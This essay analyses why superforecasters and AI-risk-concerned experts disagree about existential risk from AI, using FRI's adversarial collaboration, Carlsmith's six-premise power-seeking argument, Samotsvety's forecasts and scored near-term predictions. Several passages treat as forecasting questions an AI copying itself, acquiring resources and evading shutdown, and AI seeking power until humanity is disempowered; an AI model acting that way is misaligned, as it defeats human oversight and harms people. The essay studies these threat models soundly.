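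FRI found a much larger difference on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said "never". Rosenberg and colleagues therefore count timelines among the main sources of disagreement. They mean the time until AI far surpasses people in every relevant domain. The sceptics expected that to happen long after powerful AI arrived.

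If "advanced AI" meant AI with this much power, disagreement about whether it will arrive could explain much of the gap. To explain half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, the concerned group would have to think such AI about 13 times as likely by 2100 as the sceptics did, for example 90% against 7%. The sceptics' median date of 2450 makes a figure as low as 7% plausible, but FRI asked for a year, not a probability by 2100.

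This definition also makes much of the danger part of arrival. An AI with that much power over people has already overcome most of the obstacles that the sceptics thought would protect humanity, such as regulation, slow adoption and a lack of capable robots. Doubts about whether AI will overcome those obstacles count towards arrival under the "displacement" definition, but towards conditional risk under the "powerful AI" definition. More of the disagreement therefore counts as disagreement about timelines when AI must have done more in the world to qualify as having arrived.

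The date of arrival could matter too, but FRI did not ask participants when before 2100 they expected powerful AI to arrive. If the sceptics expected it in the 2090s, they would have reason to rate the risk by 2100 very low, even if they thought it as dangerous as the concerned group did.

### How to measure a crux

Participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI used those answers and each person's overall risk estimate to calculate what their estimate would be if the answer was no.

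One score, the value of information (VOI), measures how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast:

VOI = P(yes) × KL(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × KL(risk if no, risk now)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In one example from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her risk estimate would rise to 28% if that happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. The question's value of information (VOI) is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.217, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum. That was typical of the concerned group's better cruxes.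 Many questions had a VOI of zero, and FRI's *adversarial collab* data page gives the example of someone who put the risk at 3% whether or not AI-assisted cyberattacks became common and deadly.

The other score, the value of discrimination (VOD), measures how much closer two people would be, on average, once they knew the answer. It starts from the disagreement D between their risk estimates, a and b:

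D = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

VOD = D now − [w × D if yes + (1 − w) × D if no]

Here w combines the two people's probabilities of a "yes" by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive VOD means the answer is expected to bring their views closer together, and a negative one means it is expected to push them apart.

The best crux was whether METR or a similar group that tests AI for dangerous abilities would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. The pair with the median VOD on this question was a sceptic FRI calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael.

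| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise chance of a "yes" is 22.2%. The disagreement measure D is 0.493 now, and would be 0.696 after a "yes" and 0.401 after a "no". The weighted average of those two outcomes is 0.466, so the answer should remove a little over 5% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap and report a fall of 1.22 percentage points, but 5.35% is a share of D, which isn't measured in points. Averaging the gaps after a "yes" and after a "no" directly gives a fall of about 1.0 point. By either method, the best short-term crux should remove roughly one point from a gap of about 20.

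Most of that point comes from the case in which years pass without AI showing these abilities, which would somewhat reassure Yael. Blake's view would hardly change whether or not AI showed them.

### Why a crux needs a disagreement about likelihood

VOD is useful for judging timelines because a consistent person's forecasts after "yes" and "no", weighted by their own chance of each, must average to their current forecast. If Blake and Yael had agreed on how likely a "yes" was, the average gap between them could not have shrunk. It shrinks because the compromise probability of a "yes" is lower than Yael's own, which gives extra weight to Yael's more reassuring forecast after "no".

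A positive VOD therefore plays a role similar to the arrival component, with the crux in place of the arrival of advanced AI. In FRI's hypothetical example of a near-perfect crux, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both think it would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether the growth will happen, and the crux scores 99% of the maximum.

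For the median pair, learning the answer to the best real crux should remove about 5% of the disagreement, though the figure was higher for some pairs. Flint, a sceptic, put the chance of a "yes" on the METR question at 1%, while Riley, who was concerned, put it at 55%. Learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

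Different expectations about any single event by 2030 explain little of the typical disagreement. The groups hardly differed on some measures of AI progress. The sceptics gave a 70% chance that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and the concerned group gave 65%. Learning whether AI would help push US growth to 4% a year had no value of information for the median person in either group.

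But these results can't rule out a disagreement about timelines after 2030. Two people could expect the same AI in 2030 and very different AI in 2050. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't coherently expect to change their mind by much. If they saw more than a 10% chance of later raising their estimate to 1%, their estimate today would have to be above 0.1%. FRI scored each crux alone, so it's unclear how much several surprises together would change anyone's estimate.

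Assuming a "yes" on the METR question gives a rough idea of how the sceptics would judge the risk if dangerous AI came early. In the study's main table, their median would rise tenfold to 1%, while the concerned group's would stay at 25%. The ratio between the groups would fall from 250 to 25, but the gap in percentage points would barely change. An appendix instead gives medians of 0.25% and 30.5%, a ratio of 122, so how far the ratio would fall is very uncertain, but most of the gap in percentage points remains with either set of figures.

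For *Conditional Trees*, FRI also searched for informative questions, using AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities. FRI considered some of that project's cruxes for the adversarial collaboration. A better set of questions might close more than the 5%, though Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that any single question could close most of such a wide gap. They reason that if one could, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

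### Growth that reassures some and alarms others

One crux with a later deadline was whether TAI, defined as 15% growth as in the XPT's postmortem survey, would arrive by 2070. The median sceptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 43%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.

The apparently large disagreement about timelines accounts for 6% of the gap in catastrophe risk when the Shapley method includes the risk without explosive growth. Disagreement about the risk with such growth accounts for 26%, and about the risk without it for 68%. If explosive growth came, the sceptics would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% and the concerned group at 26%. Without it, they put the risk at 0.10% and 19.75%. Multiplying the medians and splitting the gap on a logarithmic scale gives arrival 44% and conditional risk 56%, but this leaves out the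 remainder, the risk without explosive growth, which is about nine-tenths of the sceptics' total risk and half of the concerned group's. Arrival's share is also 6% in the XPT's TAI split with the remainder included.

If the concerned group adopted the sceptics' 2% for growth and kept their other answers, their estimate would fall only from about 22% to 20%.

Participants disagreed about how growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Across both groups, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Vincent, in the concerned group, put the risk at 60% with growth and 13.9% without it, reasoning that AI able to transform the economy would have much in common with AI able to destroy humanity. Stella, also in the concerned group, put it at 1% with growth and 19.8% without it. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella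 took growth to mean that people had learned to control very capable systems.

Stella would become more worried if growth never came, and the sceptics were nearly certain that it would not, so the answer would probably push the groups further apart. For the median pair, it would increase the disagreement by about 5%. If people who think like Stella came to agree with the sceptics about growth, the gap in their risk estimates would widen.

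### The next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of harms over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being so severe that people in the typical country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The actual score in 2020–2022 was about 5.7.) Harms counted only if AI caused them, whether through human misuse, an accident or goals of its own.

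| When one of these harms first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a 30% chance of severe harm for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, again because medians need not sum to the overall figure.) The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later.

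FRI changed both the period and the kind of harm, so the near-agreement does not by itself show that the groups differ mainly about when AI will do its damage. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics'. Counting the milder harms, still by 2100, lowers the ratio to 4.6, and extending the period to 1,000 years lowers it to 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the wider definition of harm removes about 70% of the gap and the longer period another 24%. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and the longer period then reduces it to 10.

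In their forecasts for 2100, the sceptics gave 4% to a collapse in well-being from human misuse of AI, 2.5% to one without human intent, 1% to the loss of half the population, and less than 0.1% in total to the three kinds of extinction on the list. FRI did not ask about extinction alone over 1,000 years, so the sceptics may have seen a real chance of widespread misery over that period but very little chance of extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. This is correct if "catastrophe" includes widespread misery, but it does not mean that they expect extinction to happen a few centuries later than the XPT experts do.

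A difference in timing alone also explains the figures poorly. The sceptics' medians add up to about a 20% chance of any of these harms by 2200, a little over half of what the concerned group expected by 2100.

### Twenty-two people, chosen to disagree

The study could not measure the gap in any wider population, because it chose participants whose views were far apart. FRI selected the sceptics partly for their low forecasts, their clear reasoning in the XPT and their willingness to cooperate. Superforecasters whose low estimates rested on doubts about AGI's arrival may have been less common in this group than in the XPT. If so, the finding that arrival explains none of the gap may not apply to superforecasters in general.

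Although each group had only 11 people, their agreement about powerful AI probably isn't due to one or two answers. Each group's median chance that powerful AI would *not* arrive fell within the middle half of the other group's answers. The rankings of cruxes are less reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues drew many random samples from their participants to see how the rankings might have looked with different people. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but the order of many others was mostly due to chance.

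Some conditional forecasts also changed when participants spent longer on them. Assuming that AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after about an hour. The disasters therefore went from raising the group's estimate to slightly lowering it. One participant gave 90% and another 6%. Small differences in the crux scores shouldn't count for much when the inputs can change this much.

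### Slow change and the burden of proof

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement isn't about AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

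A concerned participant, Teshi, described the difference as one between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Suppose a sceptic lists five things that must all happen for humanity to die out, and gives each a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then 0.24%. If someone else lists three things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 90% chance, the risk is 27%. Neither person has assumed anything outlandish, but their estimates differ more than a hundredfold because one listed the conditions for extinction and the other listed the conditions for survival.

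Such a difference could affect forecasts of when AI will arrive as well as how dangerous it will be, since people who expect slow change have reason to expect AI later. In this study, it had little effect on the sceptics' forecast of powerful AI by 2100. It seems to have had more effect on what they expected afterwards, including how long AI would take to spread through the economy, gain control of physical resources and become able to kill everyone.

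Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about which side had the burden of proof. One pointed out that nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that could kill everyone, so the concerned side has to explain why the future will differ from the past, which takes longer arguments. Another agreed but thought this was no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader added that an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it.

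The second reader is right that difficulty is no reason to give an argument more weight. But FRI had chosen these sceptics partly because they still gave low forecasts after months of debate in the XPT, so their refusal to change their forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be from superforecasters picked at random. Precedent alone can't settle the matter either, because the two sides disagree about which precedent applies. A third reader noticed that the concerned group's list of arguments began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' summary of the concerned case left this claim out. The sceptics may have understood the individual arguments better than the starting point behind them.

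The groups also differed over whose judgement counted as evidence. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become much more worried about AI. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their risk estimates. If that happened, the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change.

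## Do forecasts made premise by premise show the same pattern?

FRI chose the participants in its adversarial collaboration because they disagreed, so their answers need checking against other forecasts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) allows such a check because it divides the path to disaster into steps that other people could forecast one at a time.

The argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. If developers build very capable AI systems without being able to control the systems' goals, those systems may have reason to take power from people and keep it. Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, turned this into six premises. Each has a deadline of 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

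1. **Timelines:** It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy. The systems also make plans, based on a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power would do for them.
2. **Incentives:** People have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty:** It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
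4. **High-impact failures:** Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas.
5. **Disempowerment:** This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. **Catastrophe:** That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future.

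The first premise is about whether advanced AI will arrive, and the other five together make up the conditional risk. Carlsmith gave the first a 65% chance but did not argue for that figure, and he encouraged readers with different forecasts to use their own.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the argument. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them with expertise in AI, answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their forecasts in a last round in May 2023. The table shows the final medians and each premise's share of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

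| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 27% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | |

Arrival explains none of this gap, because the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would come. If they had used Carlsmith's probability of 65%, their risk estimate would have been lower and the gap wider. The first premise only requires that the systems could be built, so the second, about whether people would want to build them, is arguably also about arrival. If both are counted, arrival's share of the gap becomes −10%.

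Carlsmith and the superforecasters are closer on the first four premises than their final estimates suggest. Together, those premises give a 14% chance of trillion-dollar damage on Carlsmith's figures and 10% on the superforecasters'. The two forecasts differ much more on the fifth premise, that humanity would then be permanently disempowered. Carlsmith thought a world that had failed to prevent so much damage would be in serious trouble, though it might still recover. The superforecasters gave it a 95% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment, which fits the view of some XPT teams that governments would fight back against a dangerous AI.

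Carlsmith later called the sixth premise largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, since whether it holds depends partly on how good a future run by AI might be. Without that premise, the estimates are 5.4% and 0.5% for disempowerment, and arrival accounts for −9% of the gap.

Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% is only five times the superforecasters' 1% median for the argument as a whole. Dividing each estimate by the corresponding probability that advanced AI will arrive gives conditional risks of about 7.7% for Carlsmith and 1.25% for the superforecasters. This sixfold difference is the same as the one between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters when they assumed AGI.

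By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence that advanced AI will arrive can't have been the only reason, because certainty about the first premise would have raised the original estimate only to 7.9%. Even if Carlsmith had become certain of that premise, disagreement about arrival would explain no more than a tenth of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' 1%.

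### Checking the answers person by person

Forecasting in steps can distort the result, partly because it is hard to imagine the earlier premises being true. Carlsmith also warned that people may avoid probabilities close to 100%, in which case every extra premise lowers the overall estimate. And a catastrophe could happen in a way that the premises leave out. Carlsmith still got about 5% when he restated the argument with only three premises, but this is a weak test, since someone who had already settled on 5% was likely to reach it again.

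The superforecasters' individual answers from September 2022 are public, so we can check whether each person's overall estimate matches their answers on the six premises. At least 12 of the 21 gave an overall estimate close to the product of their six answers. Two gave estimates far above the product. One put the overall risk at 5%, though their six answers multiply to 0.007%, and the other put it at 15%, though theirs multiply to 0.4%.

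The median answers were less consistent with one another than most individuals' answers were. In September, the product of the medians was 0.9%, three times the median overall estimate of 0.3%. In May, the product was a fifth of the median overall estimate. Multiplying medians can therefore err in either direction, so the 25-fold gap in the table does not reliably measure how far the superforecasters were from Carlsmith.

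Comparing each superforecaster with Carlsmith avoids this problem. For 17 of the 21, the six answers multiply to more than zero but less than Carlsmith's 5.1%. Nine of those 17 thought arrival more likely than Carlsmith did, so their lower totals must come from the other five premises. Doubt about arrival accounts for at least half of the logarithmic gap for only two of the 17, who put its probability at 5% and 20%.

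The ten superforecasters with AI expertise gave a median probability of 75% that advanced AI will arrive, compared with 60% for the other 11. But their median estimate of the overall risk was lower, at 0.15%, compared with 0.35% for the eight others who gave a single number.

Twelve other people, including AI safety researchers and philosophers, also reviewed Carlsmith's argument and forecast the premises. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of 2.75%, roughly ten times that of the superforecasters who answered alone. Their median for arrival was 70%, almost the same as the superforecasters' 67.5%, so arrival explains only about 2% of the gap. These reviewers weren't a random sample of experts, and the superforecasters' estimate later rose to 1%, which cut the gap to less than threefold. This is still the closest thing to a repeat of the XPT's comparison,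 and arrival explains even less of the gap here than it did in the XPT.

### Samotsvety, a group of more worried forecasters

Good short-range forecasters don't always give low estimates of AI risk. The group Samotsvety recruited members with strong records on public forecasting platforms, and a few were superforecasters. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81% and the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by then at 25%, assuming in both cases that no other catastrophe comes first.

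Eleven members answered, and they disagreed much more about takeover than about the arrival of transformative AI. Their forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5% for takeover, a factor of about 30, and from 45% to 99.5% for arrival, a factor of 2.2. If a takeover requires transformative AI, different views on arrival can explain at most 23% of the gap between the most and least worried members, measured on a log scale.

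The group leaned towards effective altruism, partly because some members had joined through friends. The five who had not been heavily involved in the movement beforehand gave takeover a 14% chance, well below the whole group's 25%. But they gave transformative AI an 86% chance, slightly higher than the whole group did. Ties to effective altruism may explain some of the group's concern about takeover, but don't seem to explain its confidence that advanced AI is coming.

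In January 2023, the group forecast the arrival of AGI again, this time defining it as a system that could pass for human under hostile questioning by a well-informed judge. The average forecast in Samotsvety (2023) was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Epoch AI rated the group's AGI timelines the best of the judgment-based forecasts it reviewed. This rating supports the group's arrival forecasts, but not its much more contested estimates of takeover.

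Samotsvety also cautioned that its track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year, and that members who found AI important may have been more likely to take part. The first limit applies to superforecasters too, so track records aren't enough to choose between 25% and 1%.

### The same questions, put to both groups

Samotsvety and Good Judgment's superforecasters also answered closely matching questions about AGI, which makes their forecasts easier to compare. The questions came from a prize competition that Nick Beckstead announced for the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FRI used the competition's definition of AGI in the XPT's postmortem survey. Beckstead also published personal estimates.

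| | Superforecasters | Beckstead | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within about 20 years | 12% | 20% | 32% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| Existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 15% | 38% |

The competition offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved Beckstead's estimate from 15% down to 7% or up to 35%. The superforecasters' estimate was below 7% and Samotsvety's was above 35%, although members of both groups had good forecasting records.

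The superforecasters and Beckstead agreed on the chance of AGI by 2100, so they disagreed about how soon it would come and how dangerous it would be. Between the superforecasters and Samotsvety, disagreement about whether AGI will arrive accounts for about 10% of the logarithmic gap using the forecasts for 2100 and about 35% using those for the next 20 years, so the share is larger for the nearer deadline, as in the XPT.

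Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about arrival. Good Judgment's panel gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, while the XPT's superforecasters gave it 13% and its experts 20%. If Good Judgment's panel stood in for the XPT's superforecasters, the arrival component of the gap with the experts would be negative. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the panel finished after the release of GPT-4 and the XPT survey ended before it. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The same panel gave 80% to Carlsmith's first premise, which a system could meet without replacing human labour cheaply.

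The two panels also gave different conditional risks: one gave 6% for existential catastrophe by 2200, and the other gave 3% for extinction by 2200. But arrival accounts for more than 60% of the logarithmic gap between the panels, three times its share of the gap between the XPT's superforecasters and AI experts. It was therefore fair to say that the XPT's superforecasters doubted that AGI was coming, but not that superforecasters in general did.

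Samotsvety may have been so much more worried because its members spent more time on the subject, but how each group found its members may matter more. Most of Samotsvety's members had at least read Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks. One XPT superforecaster complained that their subgroup barely argued. But the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration also studied the question at length and hardly moved, so more study doesn't reliably raise people's estimates.

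### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

Samotsvety's 25% is a forecast of AI takeover, which need not end in extinction, while the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% is a forecast of extinction. The 66-fold difference therefore doesn't measure disagreement about the same event. If a takeover had a one-in-ten chance of ending in extinction by 2100, Samotsvety's forecast would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction, still more than six times the superforecasters' figure. The one in ten is only an illustration, because Samotsvety did not forecast extinction separately.

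The comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters doesn't have this problem, since they judged the same premises with the same deadline. Forecasts of AGI's arrival can also be compared where they define AGI the same way, because those questions cover only arrival. The 6% and 38% are less comparable. The superforecasters counted only catastrophes that happened by 2200 and resulted from a loss of control over AI, while Samotsvety counted any existential catastrophe caused by AI and had no end date. Some of the sixfold difference must come from Samotsvety's broader question.

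No panel appears to have forecast Carlsmith's premises again in 2025 or 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) offers a newer way to divide the risk, as part of a model of economic growth:

risk = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, and p₃ that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing. The second term adds a route that Carlsmith's chain leaves out, in which the AI's goals are well aligned but its takeover still ends in disaster, with probability p₄. Both terms include p₁ as a factor, so doubling it doubles the total risk if the other probabilities stay the same. If a panel forecast all four, the results would show how much of its disagreement came from p₁, and whether superforecasters still disagree with more worried people mainly about what happens after AI starts to do serious damage.

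## Which part of the disagreement have events tested?

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the XPT's first resolved forecasts with what happened. The 38 questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Four of the AI results show how well each group judged the speed of progress.

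Three of the four are scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to these outcomes.

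| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depended on language models improving quickly, so anyone who expected that would have done well on all of them. Treated as a single piece of evidence, the results favour the experts' forecasts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

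### Equal accuracy overall

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

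Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

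The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Different experts worked on the two subjects, and the AI experts may well have understood their field better. But people who devote their careers to a technology may also tend to expect a lot from it, and that tendency would have made their forecasts more accurate in a field that happened to move fast, even without better understanding.

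Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that never happened. Superforecasters' usual caution helped them on such questions but hurt them on questions about AI tests.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

The XPT ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so its participants might have corrected their forecasts soon afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 which suggests that AI experts learned faster than superforecasters. At first, both groups greatly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' were still too low.

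In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a further 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July.

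Experts also made some very large errors. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Their median answer was about 2054, but Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters had more recent evidence and still thought it unlikely. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

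Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. The forecasts for two tests of software engineering and AI research were also close, but the cybersecurity forecast was 20 points too low. By contrast, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts on the same panel. AI reached 94% by September of that year.

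Forecasts could also be too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, depicts an especially rapid path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. These comparisons favour people who expected rapid progress, but they don't show that the fastest forecast is always the best.

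### From test scores to AGI

These results bear on the arrival component, because someone who underestimates AI progress will probably also underestimate the chance of AGI by a given date. It is less clear how much they should raise the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070. The postmortem survey counts a system as AGI only if it replaces human labour cheaply or transforms the world as profoundly, and a system can win a gold medal in mathematics without being able to do a nurse's job.

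Economic evidence so far favors the superforecasters. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, and there had been none. This is weak evidence about 2070, but it is consistent with the view that AI can improve quickly in the laboratory and still take a long time to change the economy. The superforecasters could have been right about how long the economic effects would take even if they were wrong about test scores.

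Even if the errors about test scores convinced superforecasters that AGI was 99% likely by 2070, though, their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 would rise only from 0.225% to about 1%, assuming they still put the risk given AGI at 1%. The experts who took the survey estimated 2% while thinking AGI was only 20% likely.

The experts also underestimated progress, so they would have reason to raise their forecasts too. The next table shows what would happen if both groups agreed on a higher chance of AGI and kept their other answers. It includes the remainder risks implied by the survey medians, about 0.11% for superforecasters and 1% for experts.

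| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters' risk | AI experts' risk | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% and 20% (survey medians) | 0.225% | 2% | 1.8 | 8.9 |
| 50% for both | 0.55% | 3.5% | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 99% for both | 0.99% | 5.95% | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Rapid progress could therefore remove the arrival component completely while nearly tripling the gap in percentage points. Most of the ratio would remain too.

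### Why conditional risk is so hard to test

None of the resolved questions tested whether AGI would be dangerous. Forecasts that assume AGI by 2070 can be scored only if it arrives by then, and the survey's extinction question covers the period up to 2100.

Even then, humanity's survival would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters. If AGI arrived by 2070 and humanity survived to 2100, superforecasters would have given survival a 99% chance and experts 94%, so the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.05. Extinction would favour the experts by a factor of six, but nobody would be alive to observe it.

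The absence of a disaster so far is even weaker evidence. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and experts put it at 0.35%. If 2030 passes without one, that will favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.003. Experts who fear AGI mostly didn't expect today's systems to kill hundreds of millions of people, so they haven't been proved wrong.

Measures of safety and control would be more informative. FRI's question about whether AI will be able to copy itself and evade shutdown by the end of 2030 is closer to what the groups disagree about.

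The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will mostly add evidence about arrival. If Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists, the experts' 9% will look much better than the superforecasters' 1%. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain only a slight advantage, because both groups thought that outcome more likely. Other questions, on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, will test whether AI has begun to change the economy as well as score higher on tests.

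### Did the more accurate forecasters see less risk?

Nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet, so FRI checked whether short-range accuracy could indicate which forecasters to trust. It sorted XPT participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. More accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

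Hadshar reports, however, that in both groups, participants with higher reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted other people's answers, gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. The difference was especially large among AI experts. The five AI experts whose reciprocal scores were in the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. The top superforecasters gave 1.82%, only slightly below their group's 2.13%.

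Atanasov (2023) lists five kinds of indicator that researchers use to identify skilled forecasters, including measures based on other people's answers. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that one such measure, how similar a person's forecasts are to their peers', can identify talented forecasters before any of the events have resolved. If the same is true of forecasts for 2100, the lower risk estimates deserve more weight.

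But this kind of measure works only when the crowd is roughly right. If most people make the same mistake, people who share that mistake score higher. This is a serious problem for forecasts about AI, because both groups underestimated progress. Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than the experts in the XPT but forecast the four AI results less accurately.

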